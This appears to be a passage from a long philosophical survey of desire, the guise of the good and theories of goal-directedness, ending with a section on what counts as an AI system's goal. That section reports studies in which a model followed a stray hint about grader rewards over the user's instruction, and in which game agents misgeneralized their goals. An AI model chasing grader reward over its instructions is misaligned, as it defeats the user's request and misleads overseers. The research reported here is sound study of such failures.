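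Davidson combined the two by treating desires as expressing evaluations. A cook who adds sage to a stew to improve its taste would naturally express his desire as "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew". From this and the belief that sage will improve the taste, he can infer that there is something to be said for adding it. This account is hard to reconcile with Davidson's earlier example of a man who has a yen to drink paint but never thinks it worth doing.

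Velleman grants that to desire something is to regard it as to be brought about, and that we may call this regarding it as good, but he denies that it is a judgement that the thing is good. He compares belief with fantasy. Someone who imagines winning a race regards it as true, in imagination, that he is winning, but only belief aims at getting the truth right. Desire would be a judgement of value only if it similarly aimed at getting right what is worth bringing about. Velleman thinks it aims only at what is attainable, since we can wish for the impossible and hope that something has already happened, but we cannot desire either.

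He supports this with another contrast. Nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because it is obviously false, but people in a silly or self-destructive mood can desire things precisely because they are worthless or harmful. This evidence depends on the examples already in dispute, since a defender of the doctrine will say that such things still appear good in some way to the people who desire them.

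Velleman's comparison with fantasy counts against identifying desires with judgements, which Tenenbaum does not do. The stick also keeps looking bent regardless of the truth. Velleman also replies that a person can "find" something attractive simply by being attracted to it, much as he can find his dinner indigestible by having a cramp. A defender therefore has to show that a desire presents its object in a certain light and does not merely incline us towards it.

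Kieran Setiya makes a parallel point about reasons in "Explaining Action" (2003). He says that someone who acts on a reason takes it as *her* reason but need not think it a good one. Suppose a man interrupts a colleague because it will embarrass her. On Setiya's view, her embarrassment can be the reason he acts on even if he sees nothing in its favour. According to Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, Williams similarly thought that getting from wanting something to thinking of it as good takes an "extra step".

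### Self-movers and full intentions

Boyle and Lavin think these objections seem convincing because the objectors already accept the causal theory of action. If an action is a bodily movement with the right mental causes, it looks arbitrary to require that one of those causes represent something as good. They reply that the theory takes for granted what it sets out to explain. If I want to go to the shop and a powerful wind blows me there, I don't get what I want. I want to get there by my own doing, so we already need the idea of acting to say what my desire is for.

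Boyle and Lavin's alternative begins with all living things that move or change themselves. A cat crouches because it is stalking a bird, and a cook mixes eggs and flour because he is baking a cake. Thompson calls this pattern naive explanation. Rain may water the plants, but it does not fall past the treetops because it is watering them. Boyle and Lavin argue that something can be on its way to an end only if it belongs to a kind with characteristic ends of its own, since otherwise we could not distinguish what it does from what interferes with it. Those ends also provide a standard by which its activity goes well or badly.

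Boyle and Lavin agree with Anscombe that an explanation of what a person is doing is true only if she knows why she is doing it, which is not so for a cat. They infer that when she decides what to do, her grounds must connect with ends that belong to human beings. The question "What speaks in favour of doing this?" is about goodness, just as "Is it so?" is about truth. She can ask it without using the word "good", as someone can consider whether it is raining without using the word "true".

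The argument explains why the doctrine matters to anyone who believes in final causes, but its inference about the agent's grounds is open to question. A cook can know that he is mixing eggs and flour because he is baking a cake without connecting the cake to any end that belongs to human beings as such. Setiya could agree that the cook knows his reason but deny that he must approve of it. Boyle and Lavin grant that an agent sometimes does what he judges to be worthless, but they hold that the action must even then appear good to him in some way. They rely on the comparison with perception to explain such cases, so the problems with that comparison also affect their account.

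*The Guise of the Bad* (Raz 2016) limits the doctrine in a different way, to actions done with an independent intention, such as the intention to fly to New York next week. According to Raz, people do these things because they believe there is some good in them. He distinguishes an independent intention from the control that is simply part of doing something on purpose. A man who runs his fingers through his hair while thinking does it intentionally, but he usually has no independent intention to do it and sees no reason for it. The same can be true of someone who kicks a chair in anger.

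Raz describes one of the remaining exceptions, a kleptomaniac who takes a tin of pickled gherkins, knowing what she is doing but seeing no reason to do it. He answers that her powers of agency are not fully working, so the doctrine can explain why she is an exception. But the original argument for the doctrine was that it explains what makes actions intentional, and Raz admits that intentional actions outside its scope weaken that argument.

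### The broken crockery

Velleman's hardest case is a man in despair. A terrible disappointment has convinced him that every attempt to improve anything is absurd. He draws the curtains, refuses invitations and smashes some crockery. He is not trying to feel better, because that would be one more attempt to improve something. He smashes the crockery because doing so is worthless, and if it began to seem good, even good for someone in despair, he would stop.

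Boyle and Lavin could say that he is getting even with the world. This is probably true of many people who break plates, but Velleman can reply that anyone who still wants to get even has not given up on everything. Tenenbaum's comparison helps less here than it did with the mother. She is tempted in spite of thinking the act bad, whereas this man is drawn to the act because he thinks it worthless.

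Anscombe had considered a similar case, Milton's Satan, who says, "Evil be thou my good." She allowed that this could make sense if Satan despised goodness as slavish and valued the freedom of refusing to submit. Velleman calls the result "a rather sappy Satan", because he turns out to love liberty and glory. If we explained the despairing man in the same way, he would have some value to pursue and would no longer be in despair.

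Raz calls a person of this kind a Luciferian. He thinks that someone who claims to act because an act is bad usually enjoys hurting someone or wants to shock people, and so sees some good in it. A true Luciferian knows that badness is not a reason and tries to make it one by defying the limits of thought. If he really comes to believe that it is a reason, the doctrine has an exception. Raz favours a second reading, which is consistent with the doctrine. On this reading, defiance moves the Luciferian, and he deceives himself into thinking that the badness of the act was his reason.

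Defenders of the doctrine that a goal must seem good to the agent can find some support in Velleman's description of the despairing man. The man still cares about doing what makes sense in light of his mood, and smashing plates makes more sense to him than washing them. If everything that can recommend an action to someone counts as a form of good, then he does see some good in smashing them. But in that case the doctrine amounts to little more than the claim that people act on considerations that matter to them. If "good" means worth doing, as Raz intends, the man is a real exception unless we disbelieve his account of himself, and the only reason to do that seems to be loyalty to the doctrine.

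### What is left of the pull

If the doctrine is false, one fallback is the simplest theory of desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this theory, Nora wants tea if she is disposed to get herself some, and any tendency to think well of tea is a side effect. Tea is still her end, in that her behaviour is directed at getting it and getting it would satisfy her. But the tea need not have any feature that makes it worth desiring. This is close to Spinoza's view that we call things good because we desire them, and it makes "attraction" merely a name for the direction in which a desire pushes.

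Alex Gregory describes a view called the guise of reasons, which keeps more of the model. On this view, we desire to act only in ways we believe we have reason to act, whether or not we think them good. Gregory suggests that Velleman accepts something like this, and it fits the despairing man, who takes the worthlessness of breaking plates as his reason for breaking them. People still respond to something that seems to them to favour an action, which is what distinguished being drawn to an end from merely having an urge, but the end need not be good or even seem good. The guise of reasons does not fit Setiya's account of the man who embarrasses his colleague, though, and it would not explain Raz's kleptomaniac.

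Aristotle's account of animals would be easier to keep if we rejected the doctrine that a goal must seem good to the agent. His explanation of the thirsty dog's behavior does not depend on whether the dog sees any value in the water, so Stocker's jealous lovers and Velleman's broken plates are not evidence against it.

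## Can goal-directedness be defined without desire or thought?

Aristotle's thirsty dog runs to the stream because it wants to drink, but other things behave in ways that bring about a particular result without wanting anything. For example, a seedling grows into a tree, and a guided missile follows a plane that swerves. Philosophers call this wider property goal-directedness, and many have tried to define it without mentioning desire or thought. Such a definition could help causal theorists of action explain "the right way" without presupposing goals.

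### The homing torpedo

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics* it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a current state and an intended one.

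*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth wrote with Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, classifies a thing's behaviour by how the thing and its surroundings affect each other, regardless of what the thing is made of. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. They argue that some machines are not purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way but is not heading for any final condition, and a gun works just as well when someone fires it at random. But a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful, because reaching a target is part of how it works.

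Suppose that a torpedo homes in on the noise of a ship's propellers:

1. The noise reaches two receivers, one on each side of the torpedo's nose.
2. If the ship is off to the left, the left receiver picks up a louder signal. The difference between the signals measures the torpedo's error, or how far it is pointing away from the ship.
3. This difference turns the rudder to the left.
4. As the torpedo swings round, the difference shrinks and the rudder straightens.
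5. If the ship swerves, the signals differ again and the correction starts over.

Engineers call this negative feedback, because the signal from the target works against the error. Every cause in the process comes before its effect. The rudder moves because of noise that has already arrived, not because of a future collision. Rosenblueth and his colleagues thought teleology had been discredited mainly because people took it to involve causes that come after their effects. They said that purpose, as they defined it, had nothing to do with causality. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds this odd, and thinks they most likely meant that purposes belong to the study of how a thing behaves in its surroundings, and causes to the study of its internal workings.

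Feedback can also go wrong. If the torpedo turns too far, it ends up with a larger error on the other side, corrects too far again, and swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, his hand swings further from side to side as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. Physiologists could test this hypothesis, whereas most definitions of purpose have not produced a testable one. But the patient also raises a difficulty for the definition, because he is still trying to drink even though the feedback that was supposed to make his movement purposeful has broken down.

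Some purposeful behaviour is too fast for feedback. A snake that strikes at a frog gets no signal from the frog in time to change the strike. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) counts the strike as purposeful, yet it also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas reconciles the two claims by distinguishing signals that guide a movement throughout from a signal that only starts it, which is all the snake needs.

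### Missing targets

Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised almost every part of this account. He noted that its definition of behaviour counts an object at rest among moving objects as behaving. He also noted that it leaves "correlation" undefined. If the word has its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, then a driverless truck that runs into a tree and stalls has reached a goal.

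His best-known objection is that people can look for things that do not exist, while a correlation or a signal requires two existing things. A knight who seeks the Holy Grail receives no signals from it and will never stand in any spatial relation to it, so the account seems to imply that his search has no goal.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They described a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a mechanism was steering. Taylor answered that behaviour is purposeful only if the agent desires something and believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about.

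While the man is in sight, the two cars may move in the same way. But if he took another road and was never there, a driver could still be hunting for him. An engineer could make the mechanical car search too, but something other than a signal from the man would then have to determine what it was searching for.

Later philosophers tried to do without the signal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes a family of theories that R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel helped develop. These theories rely on two features of behaviour. Behaviour is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome, an idea close to the one Collins later applied to action. A falcon finds its prey from any corner of a field and changes course when the prey runs.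 But a marble also rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it is released. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, notes that Nagel had to add another, rather obscure condition to exclude the marble.

Failure is a more serious problem for these theories. Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Nothing the cat does shows that it is waiting for a mouse rather than a bird. The obvious repair is to add that if a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased and caught it.

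Tugby shows how hard it is to make this repair work. Suppose that if a mouse had appeared, the cat's owner would have offered the cat salmon at that moment, and the cat would have lost interest in the mouse. The cat was still waiting for a mouse. We could require that the cat's state of mind stay the same in the imagined case, but then we face the opposite problem, because the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared, although it was not waiting for cream. We also cannot just add "unless some obstacle gets in the way". We could never list all the obstacles, and if we define an obstacle as whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the condition becomes trivial.

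Philosophers ran into the same kind of trouble when they tried to define fragility by how a glass would behave if struck. Many of them now treat fragility as a real power of the glass that explains this behaviour but does not consist in it. Tugby suggests exploring a similar view of goal-directedness, which would allow cats and missiles to have goals but would not define goals in other terms. The view resembles Sehon's claim that nothing more basic makes it true that someone directs her behaviour at a goal.

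### Because it is required

Charles Taylor proposed in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) that an explanation by goals relies on a special form of law, under which a behaviour occurs whenever the state of a system and its surroundings makes that behaviour required for a goal. For a torpedo aimed at a ship, the law would be that it turns left whenever turning left is required for hitting the ship.

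Which movement is required to reach the goal is a fact about the present. Given where the ship is and how it is moving, only a left turn will bring the torpedo to it. The law therefore mentions the goal without treating a future collision as a cause, and it can be true of a torpedo that runs out of fuel on the way. If several routes would reach the ship, no single one is required, so we would also need a principle for choosing among them, such as least effort.

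But another law seems to explain the torpedo better, namely that it turns left whenever its left receiver picks up the louder signal. The two laws usually give the same result, but if a decoy makes a noise on the right, the torpedo turns right even though it must turn left to hit the ship. Taylor held that behaviour is really purposive only if the laws governing it mention goals and don't rest on deeper laws of another form. He accepted that the torpedo therefore has no purpose. By the same standard, whether people have purposes depends on what neuroscientists discover. That is hard to believe, because we can know that a woman went for a walk for her health without finding out whether the laws governing her nerves mention goals.

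Larry Wright's *Teleological Explanations* (1976) drops this demand. On his analysis, something behaves in a certain way for the sake of a goal if two conditions hold:

- The behaviour tends to bring about the goal.
- The behaviour occurs because it tends to bring about the goal.

The torpedo's left turn towards a ship meets the first condition because it tends to lead to a collision. It also meets the second, since engineers connected the receivers to the rudder this way because turning towards propeller noise tends to lead to collisions. If the rudder had jammed and happened to swing the torpedo towards a ship, only the first condition would hold, and the torpedo would not have turned in order to hit the ship.

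Wright does not say how the tendency must lead to the behaviour. Engineers connect the two in the torpedo, evolution and learning in the dog, and a belief about walking in the after-dinner walker. Leaving this open explains why "in order to" seems to mean much the same in all three cases. Wright's analysis also handles Scheffler's cat better than the appeal to what the cat would have done. Cats crouch at mouseholes because doing so tends to lead to mice and not to cream, and this is true even if there is no mouse in this hole.

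### The leaking hose

Wright had earlier given a parallel analysis of functions. He said the heart's function is to pump blood, since hearts are there because they pump blood, and pumping blood results from their being there. Christopher Boorse attacked this analysis in "Wright on Functions" (1976). In one example, a hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist before he can repair it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise he would have mended it. In another, an obese man's weight keeps him from exercising, and he stays obese because he does not exercise. Both cases fit Wright's analysis, but releasing gas is not the function of the leak, nor is preventing exercise the function of the man's weight.

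The objection also applies to behaviour. Davidson's climber is so unnerved by the thought that opening his hand would rid him of the weight on his rope that his hand opens. Opening it does tend to rid him of the weight, and it opens because of that tendency, so he meets both of Wright's conditions. Yet he does not let go in order to be rid of the weight. Wright's "because", like Davidson's, must be restricted to causing in the right way.

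One reply to Boorse is that a thing's effect must explain how it came to be there, not just why it stays. The leak began by accident, so this requirement excludes it. But it also excludes a stone that rolled into a doorway by chance and that the householder has left there to hold the door open, which seems to be what the stone is now for.

Mark Bedau argued in "Where's the Good in Teleology?" (1992) that the analysis must include goodness. On this view, something happens for the sake of an effect only if the effect is good in some way and its being good helps explain why the thing happens. This condition would exclude the leak, and it restores Aristotle's connection between an end and what is best. It does not exclude the climber, because being rid of the danger would be good for him and he knows it. It also makes the definition depend on facts about value, which the 1943 account avoided.

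Boorse thought that a part has a function when it contributes to the goal of a goal-directed system, and he explained goal-directedness much as Nagel did. His alternative to Wright's account therefore also faces the problem of the cat at the empty mousehole.

### Looking back and looking forward

The most influential reply restricts Wright's "because" to explanations that cite a history of selection. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) argues that a thing's proper function is what its ancestors did that helps explain why copies of them still exist. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because animals whose hearts pumped blood left descendants with hearts. The leak has no function because it is not a copy of earlier leaks that released gas.

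On a selection account, the thirsty dog runs to the stream in order to drink because earlier dogs that ran to water when thirsty survived and bred. The facts that give its behaviour an end are all in the past. A desire for water, by contrast, is for something in the future, and people can desire things that did their ancestors no good, such as walking on Mars.

Millikan explains how a new goal can have its source in past natural selection. Selection has shaped our capacity to form desires, because desires have often helped to bring about what they were desires for. A new desire gets its function from that capacity, so the function of a desire to walk on Mars is to help get someone there. But this account relies on desire again, because we have to know what someone desires before we can say what the desire's function is. Millikan hoped to explain what a desire is a desire for in terms of selection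 too, which is a much larger project than defining goal-directedness.

Even in simple animals, the goal of a behaviour may differ from the benefit for which selection favoured it. Okasha discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Wright said that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, as experiments with lamps could show, and that the movement's function is to maintain their oxygen supply. Okasha thinks its function is more likely to be avoiding predators. In either case, the plankton respond to light, but selection favoured this response for another benefit. Similarly, someone who eats a cake for its taste need not be aiming at the energy that made a sweet tooth useful to her ancestors.

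Selection accounts also have the surprising consequence that a creature with no history has no purposes. Davidson imagined lightning that by chance produces an exact physical copy of him. A copy of the thirsty dog produced this way would run to the stream exactly as the dog does. Millikan accepts the consequence, and she can say that her theory is about what purposes are in the actual world and need not agree with our reactions to impossible-sounding stories. Still, the copy's run seems to call for the same explanation as the dog's. The dog's history would tell us why there are dogs that behave like this, which is a different question from what this dog is doing now.

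### Systems that keep themselves going

Organisational accounts base ends on how a living thing works now. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama say the heart is for pumping blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body need its pumping to maintain themselves, and the heart needs them in turn. On this view, the lightning dog's heart would have a function from its first beat. The torpedo has no such organisation, since it does not feed or repair itself and blows up when it reaches its goal.

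Much of what people and animals do has little to do with keeping their bodies alive, so Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea to habits. A habit strengthens itself each time someone acts on it. One habit alone is more like a parasite than a self, but a large web of interdependent habits survives under some conditions and falls apart under others. On this account, a goal temporarily organises part of the web by influencing which movements follow which.

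Barandiaran and Rama say that behaviour must meet three requirements to be truly directed at a goal. It must begin as an action related to the goal. It must adjust to disturbances or switch to other means. And it must end in a way that makes sense, with the system registering success, carrying on because it has not yet succeeded, or giving up. The third requirement goes beyond error-reducing feedback because success and failure must also affect what the system does next.

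Barandiaran and Rama apply the requirements to a mistake that infants make. A baby who has found a toy several times in one place watches someone hide it in another, then reaches for the first place again. They think the baby does have a goal, and that the mistake is a failure of coordination among its goals and its practised ways of moving. The baby's present organisation therefore provides the standard by which it has gone wrong, without appeal to what its ancestors did.

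López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, describe a self-maintaining organisation more exactly, using the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's idea that organisms are closed to efficient causation. A cell takes in food and energy from outside, but it makes the enzymes that carry out its chemical reactions, and those reactions help to make more enzymes. A torpedo's rudder, by contrast, comes from a factory. López-Díaz and Gershenson define a final cause as what a part or process contributes to the continued existence of the organisation that makes it possible. They argue that this organisation can exist only over time, because its parts wear out and the cell has to replace them at different rates.

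This gives Aristotle's seedling an end of its own without giving it a mind or making the future act on the present. A leaf's activity today helps to maintain the plant that will keep the leaf alive tomorrow. However, López-Díaz and Gershenson think that agency begins when a system anticipates possible futures and adjusts its interactions with its surroundings accordingly. In their view, self-maintenance alone does not make something an agent.

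Organisational accounts have more trouble with a prisoner who starves herself to death in protest. Barandiaran and Rama could say that she is protecting an identity made up of her habits and commitments rather than her body, but her death will end those too. If every goal contributes to a system's continued existence, it is hard to see how she could have a goal that she expects to end her own.

### The intentional stance

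López-Díaz and Gershenson object to calling something an agent whenever an observer can pick out a state that it seems to prefer, because we would then lose the difference between standards that a system produces and functions that a user or an observer gives it. Daniel Dennett is much more willing to start from the observer. In "Intentional Systems" (1971) and *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguishes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. We could work through the physics of its circuits, assume that it will work as designed, or treat it as a rational player that wants to win and knows the rules, and predict that it will choose a good move.

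Dennett calls the last approach the intentional stance. We work out what a thing ought to believe and desire, given its situation, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. He holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict in this way really has beliefs and desires. His account of goals therefore still relies on desire, but it explains what it is to have a desire without requiring any particular inner mechanism or history.

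Critics object that this makes goals depend on the observer. The dog was presumably running to the stream for a drink before anyone tried to predict it, and an observer who could calculate the movement of every particle would not need to attribute goals to anything. Dennett answers by imagining Martians who can do this. They predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone as he orders shares, but they do not see that he could have placed the same order with different movements, by dialling another number or writing a letter. Dennett concludes that they have missed a real pattern, which is there whether or not anyone takes the intentional stance.

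This is a good answer to the charge that goals are fictions, but predictive success may still be too weak a test. Biologists sometimes explain why female rats kill malformed offspring by saying that the mothers know the young will not survive and don't want to waste resources on them. Okasha uses this example to ask whether such explanations are literally true or only a helpful way of thinking. Dennett can say that natural selection has favoured the behaviour for a reason the rat does not grasp. That seems right, but the explanation predicts the killing equally well whether or not the rat grasps the reason. To decide whether the reason is the rat's own, we need to know more about the rat, such as how it behaves in other situations or what goes on inside it.

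### From goals to intentional actions

In human action, it matters even more whose goal is being pursued. Huoranszki's runner sweats unintentionally, but feedback, selection and organisational accounts can all count her sweating as goal-directed, because feedback controls it, natural selection explains why she has sweat glands, and cooling helps to keep her alive. These accounts therefore cover more than intentional action. Nahas argues that the feedback account and those it inspired leave out the agent to whom a goal belongs. The organisational accounts do better because they identify a living thing that benefits, but the runner benefits from sweating as much as from slowing down.

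Wright's conditions come closer, because they seem to answer Davidson's challenge about the woman with two reasons for her walk. Health was her goal if she went because walking tends to improve her health, but not if she went because it tends to get her out of the washing-up. Now suppose she stays at home and drinks a tonic for her health. She drinks it because she believes it tends to make her healthy, although it does not. Charles Taylor recognised the role of belief too, and said that an agent acts on her surroundings as she sees them. Replacing the actual tendency with a believed one also deals with the knight and the Grail, but it brings thought back into the definition.

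In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) similarly distinguish systems that only respond to outside influences, such as thermostats, from systems that model what would follow from their actions. Only systems with such a model can have goals in the sense of intended future states that may never come about. The model need not be conscious, so it requires less than ordinary belief, but it still represents the future. It also doesn't specify which consequences the agent is pursuing. Anscombe's man at the pump could foresee that he would cast a shadow as well as pump water, but only pumping water was his goal.

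Dennett's account does apply to intentional action, because it keeps belief and desire. Wright's can also apply if we say that the woman drinks the tonic because she *believes* it will make her healthy. But this is very nearly Davidson's theory, with her goal in place of her desire, and the climber is still a problem for it, because his hand slips as a result of what he believes letting go would achieve.

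## What plays the part of the desired end in a trained AI system?

Aristotle's thirsty dog has an obvious goal, which is to drink. With a trained AI system, several different things could play that part. Take a language model, a program that produces text, whose developers have trained it to write software. A user asks the model to fix a fault in some code, and it edits the code until the code passes its tests. There are four candidates for its end:

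- The training objective is the quantity that developers adjust a system's parameters to raise or lower. Here it is the score that a grader, often another program, gave the model's answers during training.
- A goal represented inside the system is an internal state that stands for some result and steers the system towards it, much as the dog's awareness of the stream steers the dog.
- The instruction is the user's request to fix the fault.
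- The outcome that best predicts the system's behaviour may be that the tests pass, if we predict the model best by assuming that it will do whatever makes them pass.

A model's instructions can conflict with what a grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a test in which a partly trained model received a request for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

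An instruction is therefore like the advice the doctor gave the after-dinner walker. It comes from outside, before the action, and can help cause it, but it does not determine what the action is for. The walker might go out for her health or just to please her doctor. Similarly, a model might do what a user asks because the user asked, or because doing so usually earns a high score.

### Reward as a past cause

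In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and a training program changes the system's parameters so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely. Suppose a system can press a left or a right button and has a single parameter, w. Its probability of pressing right is 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The parameter starts at zero, so the system initially presses each button half the time.

Pressing right earns a reward of 1, and pressing left earns nothing. Each time the system presses right, the training program increases w by twice the reward multiplied by the current probability of pressing left. Pressing left leaves w unchanged.

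| Rewarded presses so far | w | Probability of pressing right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 2 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 3 | 1.89 | 87% |
| 4 | 2.15 | 90% |

The developers now stop the training and disconnect the reward. Because w is still 2.15, the system keeps pressing right nine times out of ten. It does this because pressing right earned rewards in the past, but nothing inside it represents reward or predicts more of it. Reward is an efficient cause of its behaviour that acted only during training.

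A different system might estimate how much reward each button will bring and press the one with the higher estimate nine times out of ten. At the end of training, this predicting system behaves exactly like the habitual one. If both then receive a message that only the left button now gives reward, the predicting system revises its estimates and presses left nine times out of ten, while the habitual system keeps pressing right. Reward is anything like an object of desire only for the predicting system, because that system acts on its current estimates of the reward each button will bring.

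On Wright's analysis, behaviour is directed at a goal when it occurs because it tends to bring that goal about, so earning reward would be the goal of both systems during training. This explains how they came to press right, but we can't use it to predict which of them would switch buttons.

Researchers can study reward as a past cause without deciding what a system aims at. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and outside collaborators, 2026) gives a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. A trait could be a habit like pressing right or a tendency to work out what will earn reward.

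### The coin at the end of the level

An early experiment showed how far the training objective can differ from the outcome that best predicts behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play CoinRun from the pixels on the screen. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

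The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but seems to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They distinguish it from a failure of ability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

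In training, going right and going to the coin had always earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour one over the other. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

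Frequently reaching the coin is not good evidence that an agent aims at it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later version of the experiment, a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed at random, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could easily be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent also ran straight past coins it could have collected. Getting coins was a side effect of its behaviour, as better digestion is for someone who walks to strengthen his legs.

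Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues makes the agent's goal harder to name. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training objective does not determine whether this was a mistake, because the rewarded object in training was always both yellow and a line. The designers may have had lines in mind, but their intention does not establish what the agent's goal was.

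In the other experiment, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Collecting keys, a means to opening chests, had come to play the part of an end.

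Looking inside an agent may not settle what its real goal is. The agents in these experiments had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned to move in a certain direction, while the critic had learned to predict reward at a certain location. A search for the represented goal would therefore have found two candidates, and neither was the coin.

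### Which outcomes does a system intend?

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of intention that applies to people and machines. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice intends to make her plants grow when she waters them, because she would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

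The definition separates ends and means from side effects. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would not burn the garage, but if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still set the fire. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. The definition also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to work the espresso machine, because it would skip either step if someone had already done it.

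Ward and colleagues then refine the definition for actions with several reasons. Alice gives money to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and she would keep the money if she could expect only one of these benefits. Guaranteeing her one of them even if she kept it would therefore not make keeping the money just as good as giving it. Under the refined definition, Alice intends every outcome in the smallest set that would make the two choices equally good if guaranteed. The set excludes the charity's newsletter, which she will also receive, because guaranteeing it would not affect her choice.

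A further refinement excludes outcomes that happen by chance. A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine happens to turn towards the mines, the spy did not intentionally cause that turn. The final definition therefore fixes the outcome only in the circumstances where the agent intends to cause it.

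We can apply the basic definition to the two button-pressing systems by guaranteeing that the left button brings the same reward as the right. The predicting system now presses each button half the time, which shows that it was pressing right for the reward. The habitual system still presses right nine times out of ten, so it was not acting for the reward, even though reward produced its habit.

To apply the definition, we have to know what is "just as good" for the agent. Ward and colleagues represent this with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it. They also give a version of the definition based only on behaviour, and prove that the two versions agree if the agent is robustly optimal and adapts its behaviour only to gain utility. Real systems often don't meet these conditions. A system might fail to detect that a guarantee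 has made its action pointless, for example, and its action would then look habitual when it was not.

The definition also takes for granted which events are an agent's decisions. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. They conclude that Louis did not kill his uncle intentionally, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. But Davidson's climber knows whose weight is on his rope. If we treat the slip of his hand as a decision, he meets the definition, since he would be just as happy to hold on if that also rid him of the weight. To exclude his case, we have to know already that the slip was not a decision, and causal theorists of action have struggled to explain why it was not.

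Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, suggests a measure that uses probabilities and does not require a utility function. It is meant for investigating whether an autonomous system that has caused harm did so intentionally. The system's surroundings are modelled as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of what happens next. For any outcome, we can then work out the highest and lowest probability that any way of acting could give it. The difference between them is the system's agency over the outcome. The intention quotient shows where the system's actual behaviour falls between these limits:

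intention quotient = (actual probability − lowest probability) / (highest probability − lowest probability)

Suppose a self-driving car could have made the probability of hitting a pedestrian as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, and the way it drove made it 0.7. Its agency was the difference between the two limits, 0.8, and its intention quotient was (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8, or 0.75. On an icy road, the limits might have been 0.85 and 0.9. The car's agency would then have been only 0.05, and even a high quotient would be little evidence of intention.

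A high quotient shows that a system's actions made an outcome likely, but not that it acted for the sake of that outcome. If Bob's fire is sure to destroy Alice's car and nothing else would, his quotient for destroying it is 1, the same as his quotient for collecting the insurance. Ward and colleagues' definition does better here because it depends on whether Bob would still have lit the fire if he had been guaranteed the outcome without it.

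### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

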